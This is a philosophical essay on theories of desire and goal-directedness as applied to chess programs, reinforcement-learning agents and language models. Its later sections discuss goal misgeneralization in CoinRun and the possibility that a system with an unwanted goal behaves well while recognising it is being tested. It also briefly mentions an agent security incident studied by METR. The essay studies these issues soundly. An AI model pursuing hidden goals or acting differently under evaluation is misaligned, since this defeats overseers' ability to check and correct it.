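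The third reply works well against anyone who thinks a mechanical explanation automatically rules out a mental one. The first reply creates a problem for their own example. They allow that low-level goal-directedness such as homeostasis, in which a system keeps a quantity steady, might be best explained without mentioning agency. A thermostat only keeps a quantity steady, so by their standard of choosing whichever description works best, it may be better not to call it an agent.

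Levin and Resnik also write that detecting agency is "fallible, observer-dependent (not objective), and empirical". If a system counts as an agent only relative to an observer's skill, a thermostat could be an agent for a child and stop being one when she learns how its metal strip works. But if detection is fallible, observers can be wrong, which requires some fact about agency that doesn't depend on their judgement. Dennett's real patterns avoid this difficulty because a pattern can exist before anyone notices it.

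What they claim also shifts. In one place they defend "mentalistic metaphors", which only need to be useful. In another they say science requires us to count a system as a bona fide subject of behavioural science when tools usually reserved for brains lead to fruitful research on it. Dawkins wavered in the same way over selfish genes.

Success in research can't by itself turn the first claim into the second. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out a limit on the efficiency of heat engines while thinking of heat as a fluid that is never created or destroyed. His theory let engineers predict and control things and led to new discoveries, which is what Levin and Resnik ask of a description. Although no such fluid exists, the relationship he found between temperature and work still holds.

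An interpretivist can answer that wants are more like that relationship than like the fluid. If wanting something just is behaving in a way best predicted by ascribing the want, then an engineer whose ascription predicts better than any rival has shown that the ascription is true. But the engineer's success doesn't establish interpretivism, because Searle and Dretske would expect the same success from a system that behaves as if it had wants. They disagree with Dennett about what the success is evidence of.

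Some of the abilities on Levin and Resnik's list would count as evidence for more than one side. They cite computer models in which a network of genes, like Pavlov's dogs, comes to respond to a neutral signal after that signal has accompanied an effective one. If networks in living cells do the same, a state in the cell might come to control the cell's behaviour because of what that state has indicated in the cell's past. The cell would then be closer to meeting Dretske's condition than any thermostat with a metal strip, whether or not an engineer found it useful to say that the cell wanted something.

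## Game-playing programs: testing whether a system has a goal, and which one

### Winning whatever the opponent does

A thermostat has one response to a cold room, while a strong chess program varies its replies to suit almost anything its opponent tries, and those replies keep leading to a win. If the opponent stops an attack on one side of the board, the program starts another on the other side. A commentator who says that the program wants to win has noticed this pattern.

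Nate Soares made the pattern into a definition in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building AI more capable than people. He counts a system as wanting an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. The definition doesn't cover what happens inside the system. Soares thinks we might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

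Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, use "want" in the same way in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that an AI that "wants" something behaves as though it wants it, whether or not it has feelings. Another part, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A promising young player who lost all desire to win would soon play badly. Deep Blue had no desire to win and found strong moves by searching through enormous numbers of positions, yet Kasparov called one of its pawn sacrifices in an earlier match "a wonderful and extremely human move".

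If Deep Blue had no desire to win, it is odd to say that it wanted to. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow argues in *Computers Don't Want* (2025) that a computer only follows instructions, and that treating it as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". He accepts that simple instructions can produce behaviour too complex for anyone to understand, but denies that this is evidence of desire. He is right, since nobody can predict the weather a month ahead either, and that doesn't show that the weather wants anything. But Soares's evidence is that spectators could predict that Deep Blue would beat almost anyone, even though they could rarely guess its next move. A commenter on Fortnow's post also asked whether brains do anything fundamentally different, and Levin and Resnik ask much the same question in defence of cells.

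The complaint that Soares has redefined the word is fair on some theories of desire but not others. On a pleasure-based theory, he has left out pleasure, the essential part. He has kept much more of the dispositional theory, although his definition doesn't mention belief, and Anscombe's "trying to get" describes Deep Blue quite well. As with Dawkins's "selfish", readers may supply what the definition leaves out. Fortnow complains that the book later treats an advanced AI as acting in its own interest. The behavioural definition doesn't justify that, since a system can steer towards an outcome that does it no good.

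*Chess bots do not have goals* makes a different objection, that a chess program doesn't protest when its opponent makes an illegal move, look for weaker opponents or arrange more games. "Trying to win" predicts its choices among legal moves, but many other goals would lead to the same choices, and few of them would look like trying to win outside the game. The post replies to a document in which MIRI wrote that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". A MIRI staff member answered that the chess example was only meant to show relentlessness within a domain, and that chess programs are safe because they can do so little.

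The two sides agree about everything a chess program does, but disagree about how wide a range of obstacles a thing must overcome to count as wanting the result. Soares's phrase "wide variety" doesn't specify how wide. Chess contains more positions than anyone could list, but they are all obstacles of one kind. It seems reasonable to say that the program wants to win, in the behavioural sense, as long as the obstacles are chess moves, but not to predict from this what happens when someone tips over the board.

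### A goal against a mechanism

Several researchers have tried to replace such judgements with a calculation. An invented example shows the basic idea. Suppose that a program has 30 legal moves in each position and that a much stronger program tells us which one is best. On one hypothesis, the first program moves at random, so each move has a probability of 1/30. On the other, it is trying to win and finds the best move with a probability of 0.8. If it plays ten best moves in a row, the evidence favours the goal by

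$$\left(\frac{0.8}{1/30}\right)^{10}=24^{10}\approx 6\times 10^{13}$$

or about 60 trillion to one. A few mistakes make little difference. If the goal hypothesis spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the other 29 moves, each mistake divides the odds by about 5, and seven best moves out of ten still favour the goal by about 40 million to one.

But random play is an easy hypothesis to beat. A sceptic could propose that the program contains a table that lists the best move for each of these ten positions. This hypothesis gives every observed move a probability of 1, so the same ten moves favour it over the goal hypothesis by (1/0.8)¹⁰, or about 9 to 1.

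The sceptic, however, wrote the table after seeing the moves. Before the game, there were 30¹⁰ possible tables for those positions, about 590 trillion. If all are equally likely, the hypothesis that the program follows some table gives the ten moves a probability of one in 590 trillion, the same as random play, so the goal hypothesis regains its advantage. It keeps that advantage only if the program meets new positions. If the program replayed the same game repeatedly, the table that fitted the first game would predict every later move with certainty, and after fifteen replays the table hypothesis would be ahead.

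The program's code is a stronger alternative to the goal explanation than any table of positions, because it is far shorter and predicts the program's moves in new games. But the code of a program like Deep Blue contains instructions to search for moves that lead to checkmate. The code explains how the program pursues a win, so a person could accept both the mechanical description and the goal.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this sort of comparison into a general test. They compare two families of hypotheses. A device is a rule that takes what a system has observed and done so far and gives the probabilities of its next output. An agent has a utility function, which assigns a value to outcomes, and usually takes the action that leads to the most value. If the two families start with equal odds, then

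$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

where *M*<sub>g</sub> is the probability that the agent family gave to the observed behaviour, averaged over its members according to their initial plausibility, and *M*<sub>d</sub> is the same for devices.

They tried the test on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices reacted only to the square in front and to the last move, while their agents headed for a balloon with occasional mistakes. When a triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the test favoured an agent over a device by more than 900 to 1. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the odds in favour of an agent were even higher because a device was very unlikely to get there at all. The test classed triangles that ran in circles or followed walls as devices. The rule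 "turn when there is a wall in front" predicted the wall-follower's path better than a goal of avoiding walls did.

One of the paths shows how much the result depends on the hypotheses an observer considers. The triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course and went to another. It came out as almost certainly an agent when the agent family included agents that could change their goals, but the device family explained the path better when every agent had to keep one goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, and describe their result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's knowledge.

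Making the device family as broad as possible also causes a problem. If it includes every computer program, with shorter programs more plausible, it includes programs that work out what a given agent would do and then do that. Anyone can turn an agent hypothesis into a device hypothesis by adding such a program, so the agent hypothesis's advantage can never exceed the penalty for the added length. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices that need a lot of computing time. This is sensible for an observer with limited time, but it makes the verdict depend partly on how fast the observer can compute.

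AlphaGo, the program that defeated leading professionals at the board game Go, includes a policy network that can choose a move without calculating ahead. Orseau and colleagues call this network entirely reactive, but a mechanical description of it would be a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. By their test, there can be a strong case for describing a system as having a goal even if no part of it plans ahead.

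### What if the moves had other effects?

A system can produce a useful result by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. Someone who looked only at what the rock does might wrongly conclude that it is trying to stop the water. The paper instead tests whether a system would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets prices to make money would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

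The main illustration is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it tries to go right, and 0.3 if it tries to go left. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times out of four, these chances swap, and a mouse whose goal is the cheese should start trying to go left.

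Kenton and colleagues represent this with two sorts of variable. Some describe a single trial, such as the mouse's choice and where it ends up, while others describe the rules that hold across trials, such as how slippery the ice is and how the mouse chooses which way to go. An experimenter changes one of the rules about the world, gives the mouse time to learn about the change, and sees whether its way of choosing changes too. Given enough of these experiments, an algorithm can identify which variables are decisions and what those decisions aim at. Like Adams and Dickinson's experiment on rats that had come to dislike sugar pellets, the method tests whether an action depends on what it leads to.

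The thermostat wired to an air conditioner fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat and the process that created it as a single agent. They take the same view of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out actions and the training procedure makes those that bring reward more likely. The procedure would produce a different policy in a different world. Once training is over, the policy usually can't change, so the finished program is not an agent by itself.

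This test divides game-playing programs unexpectedly. Suppose a chess tournament allows pawns to promote only to knights. A program like Deep Blue works out the consequences of its moves, so correcting its list of legal moves would change how it played throughout the game. A network that goes straight from positions to moves, as AlphaGo's can, would need retraining. The network that *Agents and Devices* gave strong reason to describe as having a goal therefore fails this test. Even the search program's success is open to argument, because it is hard to say whether editing its list of legal moves informs it of the new rule or replaces it with a different program. This difficulty doesn't arise with a human player, because we can tell her the new rule.

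### Measuring how far a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that comes in degrees. They start from the intentional stance, on which we may ascribe a goal to a system as far as doing so helps predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, compares two predictions of a system's choices. One assumes that the system chooses at random. The other assumes that it pursues a particular utility function *U* with some degree of competence, and is otherwise as random as possible. For a policy π that makes decisions *D*,

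$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_D\left(\log\pi'(D)-\log\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

Here *n*<sub>D</sub> is the number of options, and π′ ranges over the policies that a system pursuing *U* might follow at each level of competence. π′(*D*) is the probability of the choice given what the system can observe. The term in brackets is the logarithm of the ratio from the chess example, where each best move contributed log 24, or about 3.2.

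In their simplest case, a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and can go either way. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the maximum for a choice between two options. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19, and if it chooses at random, it scores zero. The score doesn't depend on the units of utility, and it is zero for any goal that the system cannot affect. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that such cases could be given a negative score, but they think a positive score is right because the mouse's behaviour is no accident.

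The researchers also computed the measure for policies on a four-by-ten grid with a cliff along one edge. The score fell as the policies made more random moves. It also fell when the researchers enlarged the target, even though the policies were still optimal, because many policies succeed at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at it. When an algorithm searched for the goal that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed high. The policies always went to the nearest part of the target, so they appeared to want to reach those squares in particular, and the algorithm's best-fitting goal was narrower than the one for which they were optimal.

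MEG depends heavily on which variables we use to define the goal. If they include the system's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the top score, since we can say that the system wants to do exactly what it does. If they leave out what the system is really pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of how much evidence a set of variables provides that a system has a goal, so a low score doesn't prove that it has none.

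*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MEG's definition and concludes that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that Chiappetta and Mahari based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. The test grades AI systems on whether they keep a stable purpose, foresee the results of their actions, act without prompting and stay committed over time, and regulators could use the grades as thresholds. Systems that merely react, without representing a goal, get the lowest grade for purpose. A game-playing network could be hard to grade, because it may keep playing to win despite every attempt to divert it, yet have no explicit representation of a win.

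### Agency relative to a frame

The tests disagree with one another, and each depends on choices someone makes before applying it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such choices are unavoidable. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, as do several of those behind the tests. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, which they divide into four: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They claim that judging whether a system meets each condition requires a further commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

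To test whether a system has a goal, we need to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin. For a program that plays with the help of a neural network, the agent might be the whole network or only its last few layers, with everything before them counted as surroundings. To identify the source of an action, we need to choose which causes to include in our model, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that whether their test finds an agent may depend on this choice.

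The problem is sharpest for goals, because any behaviour fits some goal. A utility function that values every outcome at zero makes all actions equally good, so it fits whatever a system does. Abel and colleagues suggest that we could even credit a rock with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, we need a principle, such as a preference for simple or useful goals. Whether a system adapts also depends on what we count as a change. We can call a chess network adaptive because it gives different moves in different positions, or fixed because it always gives the same move in the same position.

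Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They have not yet defined frames mathematically or proved their claim, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

Their conclusion is compatible with agency being a matter of fact. A seated passenger on a train is motionless relative to her seat and moving at 100 miles an hour relative to the track. Both are facts, and anyone who knows the train's speed can work out one from the other. Likewise, the result of Orseau's test is a fact once an observer has fixed a list of hypotheses and their initial odds. The same point applies to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, because the person asking doesn't decide how well a given model fits a given system.

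Physicists have rules for converting measurements from one frame of reference to another, and they know of quantities that are the same in every frame. Nobody has yet found a rule for converting judgments about agency between frames, so two people who use different frames may have no way to show that they are describing the same fact.

Abel and colleagues make the further claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. But the rock's supposed goal, like that of Dennett's lectern, adds nothing to our predictions, and they mention that we might select frames by their power to predict or explain. If we select them this way, some frames are better than others, and a verdict that holds in nearly all the good ones deserves more confidence than one that changes with small adjustments to the frame. A person counts as an agent on every test in this section, while the network that chooses moves without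 looking ahead passes one test and fails another.

Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that an organism's own workings determine its boundary and its norms, so it doesn't matter that an observer could draw the boundary elsewhere or fit other utility functions to its behaviour. An advocate of frames could say that deciding what counts as determining one's own boundary also requires a choice. The advocate's argument is much more convincing for a chess program, which doesn't maintain a boundary. We can include its library of openings, the computer it runs on and the person who moves the pieces for it, or leave them out, and we can't determine which is right from anything the program does.

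### The coin at the end of the level

Even if we agree that a program has a goal, we may disagree about what the goal is. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2022 by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, describes a set of experiments on this. The best known used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past gaps and monsters to a coin. The researchers trained a program on levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded it for getting the coin. When they then put the coin elsewhere, the program was still good at avoiding monsters and jumping over gaps, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

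Observing more runs in the original levels could not have revealed this, because anything that reaches the coin there also reaches the end. Each run therefore has the same probability under "it wants the coin" as under "it wants to get to the end", and the two goals would get the same MEG score. Suppose we then test the program in levels where it can reach only one of the two, and it has a 0.9 probability of choosing whichever one it wants. Five of these levels in which it runs to the end would multiply the odds in favor of "it wants to get to the end" by 9⁵, or about 59,000, while a million of the original levels would leave the odds unchanged.

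MacDermott and colleagues mention this research when they discuss the limits of their own measure. They suggest, as an idea for future work, that a true goal might be one that still predicts a system's behaviour when circumstances change, whereas a spurious goal predicts it only because it happened to coincide with the true one. The idea needs some limit on which changes count, because almost any goal stops predicting behaviour if circumstances change enough, as when Nora stops looking for tea because her kitchen is on fire.

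Langosco and colleagues also found that the program missed the coin much less often if they had placed it randomly in a small share of the training levels. In 2023 another group, which included Alexander Turner, looked inside a related network that had been trained to steer a mouse through mazes where the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. They found parts of the network that tracked the cheese's location, and by altering those parts they could sometimes send the mouse somewhere else. But the mouse didn't always go for the cheese, and they concluded that the network had several goals and that the situation affected which one it pursued.

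Examining a program's internal workings may become more important as programs improve. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with an unwanted goal may behave well because doing so is useful to it, so good behaviour is weak evidence of a good goal. In CoinRun, researchers could distinguish the program's goal from the intended one by moving the coin, but they might never see such a difference in a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

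### Function, training and present behaviour

In 1986, Dretske discussed a natural counterpart of the CoinRun program. Some bacteria that live in water contain tiny magnets, which line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north is also downwards, so swimming that way takes them away from the surface, where the oxygen would kill them. If someone moved them to the southern hemisphere, they would swim up towards the surface and die.

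We can describe the displaced bacteria as trying to reach water low in oxygen and failing, or as trying to go north and succeeding, with fatal results. The magnets spread because they led bacteria to safe water by pointing north, so evolution doesn't clearly favour either description. Ruth Millikan chooses the first because the bacteria needed safe water, while others choose the second because the magnets can detect only north. Both sides agree about what happened to the bacteria's ancestors, so a more detailed history wouldn't settle the disagreement.

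Training doesn't settle which goal the CoinRun program has, either. The researchers who built it wanted it to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. But whenever it got the reward, it had also reached the end of the level, so its training runs fit both goals. Because the program learned, it may meet Dretske's condition for acting for a reason, but its learning doesn't show whether that reason was the coin or the end of the level.

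Kenton's test gives a third answer, which is that the program and its training, taken together, aim at the coin. If the researchers had moved the coin during training, training would have produced a program that followed it. The finished program, taken alone, runs to the end of the level. Someone who asks what "it" wants therefore has to say whether "it" means the finished program or the program together with its training.

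A program's present dispositions give a more definite answer about its goal than its history does. Before anyone moved the coin, there was already a fact about what the program would do, though nobody knew it. The same approach works for Deep Blue. When Kasparov beat an early version in 1996, he tried to give it nothing definite to calculate towards. He wrote that it drifted without a plan whenever it couldn't win material, attack the king or satisfy another of its programmed priorities. Its designers wanted it to win, and for most of a game following those priorities amounted to the same thing, but it still followed them when the two diverged.

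We already treat people this way. Soares observes that visitors from another planet who watched early humans might have thought they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. Then people invented birth control, and it turned out that they had wanted things such as good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which used to go along with having descendants. Nobody concludes that a couple who use contraception really want more children just because natural selection favoured their ancestors' desires. Soares thinks an AI system's goals are likewise unlikely to be exactly the ones its programmers intended.

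If this is right, evolution and training explain how a thing came to have its wants, and may also explain what its parts are for, but its dispositions are better evidence of what it wants now. A defender of Millikan's approach could object that dispositions alone leave no room for mistakes, since whatever a system does would count as what it was trying to do. One possible reply is that a pattern of behaviour across many situations can set a standard that a single run fails to meet. For example, the CoinRun program sometimes falls into a gap on its way to the end of the level, and we can call this a failure because it jumps in most similar levels.

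However, dispositions don't always identify a single want. A program that runs past the coin may be trying to reach the end of the level, touch the wall there or just keep going right. We could distinguish some of these possibilities by testing it on a level that ends on the left. But the program may do one thing in some levels and another in others, as the mouse did in the maze. We could then say it has several wants or one complicated want, and there may be no fact about which description is correct.

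The bacteria in Dretske's example go wherever their magnets point, and nothing they meet in the water changes their course, so their behaviour gives no support to the claim that they are seeking water low in oxygen. Biologists have since found that many magnetic bacteria also detect oxygen. Some swim in either direction along the magnetic field and turn back when the oxygen level is wrong. An observer can predict where these bacteria will turn by assuming that they are heading for water with the right amount of oxygen, but not by assuming that they are heading north.

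## Language models: theories of desire applied to software that talks

### Sentences that begin with "I want"

Language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, readily produce sentences about what they want, which wheat, peas, thermostats and chess programs never do. If a user asks a language model what it would most like to talk about, it may reply that it wants to discuss consciousness. If a person gave that reply, we would normally take it as good evidence of what they wanted.

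Saying "I want" is much weaker evidence of desire in a language model than in a person, because of how developers train the model. They first train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word. After "Nora put the kettle on because she wanted", it learns to assign a high probability to "tea". It learns how people continue a sentence that begins with "I want" in the same way. In a second phase, people or other AI systems rate its replies, and further training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Developers can also train a chatbot to deny having desires, so a denial is no better as evidence than a claim to have them.

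*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI systems for consciousness, points out that language models learned to talk by imitating people, whereas nobody supposes that animals learned to show signs of pain by imitating other animals in pain. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot that wants to help would, when asked, say "I want to help you" 95% of the time, and that a chatbot that wants nothing would say it 90% of the time because its training rewarded sounding helpful. The sentence would then multiply the odds that a chatbot wants to help by only 0.95/0.90, or less than 1.06.

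Readers also easily sense a mind behind fluent text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares this to seeing a face in a cloud, and adds that knowing the text comes from a computer may not dispel the impression. In the 1960s, people felt understood by ELIZA, a simple chatbot by Joseph Weizenbaum, although it mostly turned their statements into questions.

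A language model might still want something. Nora also learned the word "want" from other people, but she presumably wanted milk before she knew the word, so she already had a state for it to name. To find out whether a language model has such a state, we need evidence besides its testimony, and what counts as evidence depends on the theory of desire.

### Representing the world and acting in it

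According to many theories, a desire for tea represents tea, so a system that represented nothing could not have desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a 2026 philosophy article, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation. The conditions are that an internal state should carry information about the world, affect behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, share a structure with what it represents, and owe its role to some process of selection.

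One of the main examples is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity alone. The probe's error rate was 1.7%. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers left games that began with one of them out of the model's training. The model did just as well on those games, so it had not simply memorised games. Its internal states came to shape its moves because they tracked the position on the board, which is close to what Dretske required of an agent.

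A system can track a game board without wanting to win, so Goldstein and Levinstein add that a system with desires needs stable dispositions to act. They find the evidence that language models have such dispositions inconclusive. They do not see the fact that most models can only produce text as a serious obstacle. A person whose whole life took place through a keyboard could still want things, and some models now control robots, web browsers and programming tools. A coding agent, for example, can break a large task into parts, write the code, run tests and try another approach when the tests fail. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used the vocabulary of desire when it explained what had "motivated" the conduct of OpenAI's agents in a security incident.

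They mention three reasons for caution about such agents. The user sets the goal, the agent may start each session with no memory of the last, and its tendencies come from several layers of training and instruction that may conflict. The first two reasons seem weak. An accountant can want to finish a client's tax return even though the goal came from the client, and a man who forgets everything overnight can still want his breakfast. The third is more serious, because an agent with conflicting tendencies may not be pursuing anything, like the mouse in the maze that sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner.

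Goldstein and Levinstein worry most about instability. Slightly rewording a request can change a model's behaviour a great deal, whereas Nora doesn't stop wanting tea when someone rephrases the offer. In reply, they suggest that each conversation might involve a different agent, so that one wants to write a poem and another wants to win at chess, and each is consistent while it lasts. Their other suggestion is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation.

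The second reply must be testable, since almost any answer could be an attempt to please somebody. We could test it with users who hold a false belief and would enjoy hearing it confirmed. If the model corrected them and lost some of their goodwill, we would have been wrong to predict its behavior by assuming that it wants to please the user.

Experiments with bargaining games show how hard the evidence is to interpret. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study in which an earlier version of ChatGPT made higher offers after playing the other role. They take this as a sign of strategic thinking about other players. But a program that merely responds to earlier text might also change its offers this way.

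### Verdicts on a party in Smallville

Software built around a model can supply some of the missing stability. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses language agents, which add a memory and a planning routine to a language model. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each inhabitant has a file, in plain English, of what it has observed and what it wants. The program regularly passes the most relevant entries to a language model, which writes a plan for the day. The inhabitant follows the plan unless something happens to change it. One inhabitant, whose file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the others, asked which activities they would like, and used their answers to plan the party.

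Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that, on both the dispositional theory and interpretivism, this inhabitant wanted a party. It was disposed to act in ways that would bring one about if its beliefs were true, and an observer would struggle to explain its long series of conversations without that goal. They reach the same conclusion on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that a desire is an internal representation with the right causes and effects. The representation is an English sentence in a file, which makes it unusually easy to find.

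Containing the word "want" does not make such a sentence a desire. Nora could keep a note on her fridge saying that she wants to learn Italian and never open a book. The sentence in Smallville has a better claim to be a desire because the program uses it to make plans, but whether it counts as one depends on how closely the plans follow it. Suppose someone replaced the party in that sentence with a chess club. If the inhabitant then asked its neighbours about chess sets, and found another room when the first was unavailable, a dispositional theorist would have little reason to deny that it wanted a chess club.

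A critic of the dispositional theory might still object that a disposition to act is not enough for desire. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being disposed to turn on any radio he saw that was off, without getting anything out of it. Chris Heathwood uses such cases to distinguish a bare disposition to act from genuine attraction. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent might count as genuinely attracted to something when it reasons its way to it from its basic goals, but not when it acts from habit. This test may be too permissive, because someone with Quinn's disposition could reason carefully about how to reach a radio on a high shelf and still see no point in turning it on.

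Pleasure-based theories imply that language models have no desires if they cannot be conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that many philosophers explain pleasure through desire, so that a sensation is pleasant if the person who has it wants it to continue. A language agent with desires might then have a kind of pleasure too. But this reply cannot help show that the agent has desires, because explaining desire by pleasure and pleasure by desire is circular. On these theories, the answer still depends on whether language models are conscious, and there is no agreed test for that.

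On theories that tie desire to the good, whether a language model wants anything depends on whether its evaluations are its own. A chatbot can produce a favourable judgement of almost anything, but it may only be predicting what a person would write. Unlike the rats that caused trouble for these theories, a language model might represent tea as good but have no inclination to get any.

In Schroeder's theory, whether a system has desires depends on how it learns. Developers use rewards to train language models, but the rewards come from whoever or whatever rates the replies. For a model to want a satisfied user, its own representation of one would have to drive the learning. Training also usually stops before developers release a model, and the model's internal numbers then stay fixed. It can still adapt within a conversation, for example by doing better at a task after seeing a few solved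 cases, but this doesn't require a reward. So the finished model probably wants nothing in Schroeder's sense, although someone who treats the model and its training as one system, as Kenton and colleagues do, might ascribe desires to the whole.

The theory that identifies desire with directed attention is easier for software to satisfy. In Smallville, the program uses an inhabitant's goals to determine whether the inhabitant should respond to a new observation, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see this as a version of the attention Scanlon described. Engineers also use the word "attention" for a calculation in language models that determines how much each earlier word affects the processing of the current one. Models run this calculation on all text, whatever its subject, so the shared name is not evidence of desire.

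Functionalists can disagree about whether Smallville's characters have desires. David Lewis proposed identifying mental states by how well they fit everyday generalisations about the mind, such as that people usually do what they believe will get them what they want. Smallville's designers more or less built their program to fit those generalisations. A functionalist who takes the details from scientific psychology will probably say the characters have no desires, because a text file and a language model work very differently from a human brain. Critics of that approach think it rules out too much, since it could also deny desires to an intelligent alien whose brain was unlike ours.

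### A consistent ranking of outcomes

Evidence of stable preferences would best support the view that language models have desires. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The list included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders.

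They then looked for a single ranking that would fit all of a model's answers. In their statistical model, the value of each outcome *x* varies around an average *m*<sub>x</sub> with variance *v*<sub>x</sub>, and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

$$\Pr(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and both variances are 1, for example, the model should choose the better outcome 76% of the time. If the values vary less, with variances of 0.25, it should do so 92% of the time.

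Larger models fitted such a ranking better. One sign of a bad fit is a cycle, in which a model chooses the parrot over a painting, the painting over a holiday, and the holiday over the parrot. Two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three outcomes are cycles, so a model that answered at random would produce one 25% of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

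Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes that predicted the rankings from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. This is some evidence that the rankings don't exist only in the researchers' statistics. The rankings could also conflict with a model's answers about itself. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but it might deny this preference if asked directly. If it did, its choices and its answers could not both be good guides to what it wants.

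The rankings from GPT-4o and a smaller version of it also changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options or put a long stretch of unrelated computer code before the questions. This counts against the charge of instability, at least for questions of this kind.

Some models kept choosing "A", or kept choosing "B", regardless of which outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference when the format doesn't allow a model to say "neither". As evidence, they report that averaging over both orders made the rankings fit the remaining choices much better. But averaging would also cancel out a meaningless bias towards one letter, so the better fit is compatible with either explanation.

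Inferring desires from these rankings is also difficult because none of the choices brought anything about. On a dispositional theory, whether a model wants the parrot depends on what it would do to get it. The rankings of larger models were also more alike, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training text. A program that had learned how people generally rank outcomes could be just as consistent without caring about any of the outcomes.

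In the same research, the team told a language model that it was a particular American politician and asked it to choose between outcomes as before. The rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. So one model can produce different rankings depending on whose name is in the prompt. An orderly ranking is evidence of somebody's preferences, but we need another argument to show that they are the model's and not those of a character it has taken on.

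### Rooms full of letters

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested whether models act on the preferences they express. They first asked several of Anthropic's Claude models three questions about their favourite topics, 100 times each, and noted which topics came up most often. They then placed each model in a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters about the model's favourite topics, and the others had programming problems, repetitive tasks, or criticism and belittling remarks. The room arrangement changed between sessions. After a tour, the model could move around and read freely, and in later trials the researchers attached costs and rewards to its choices. Biologists use a similar method to find out how much discomfort an animal will accept in exchange for food.

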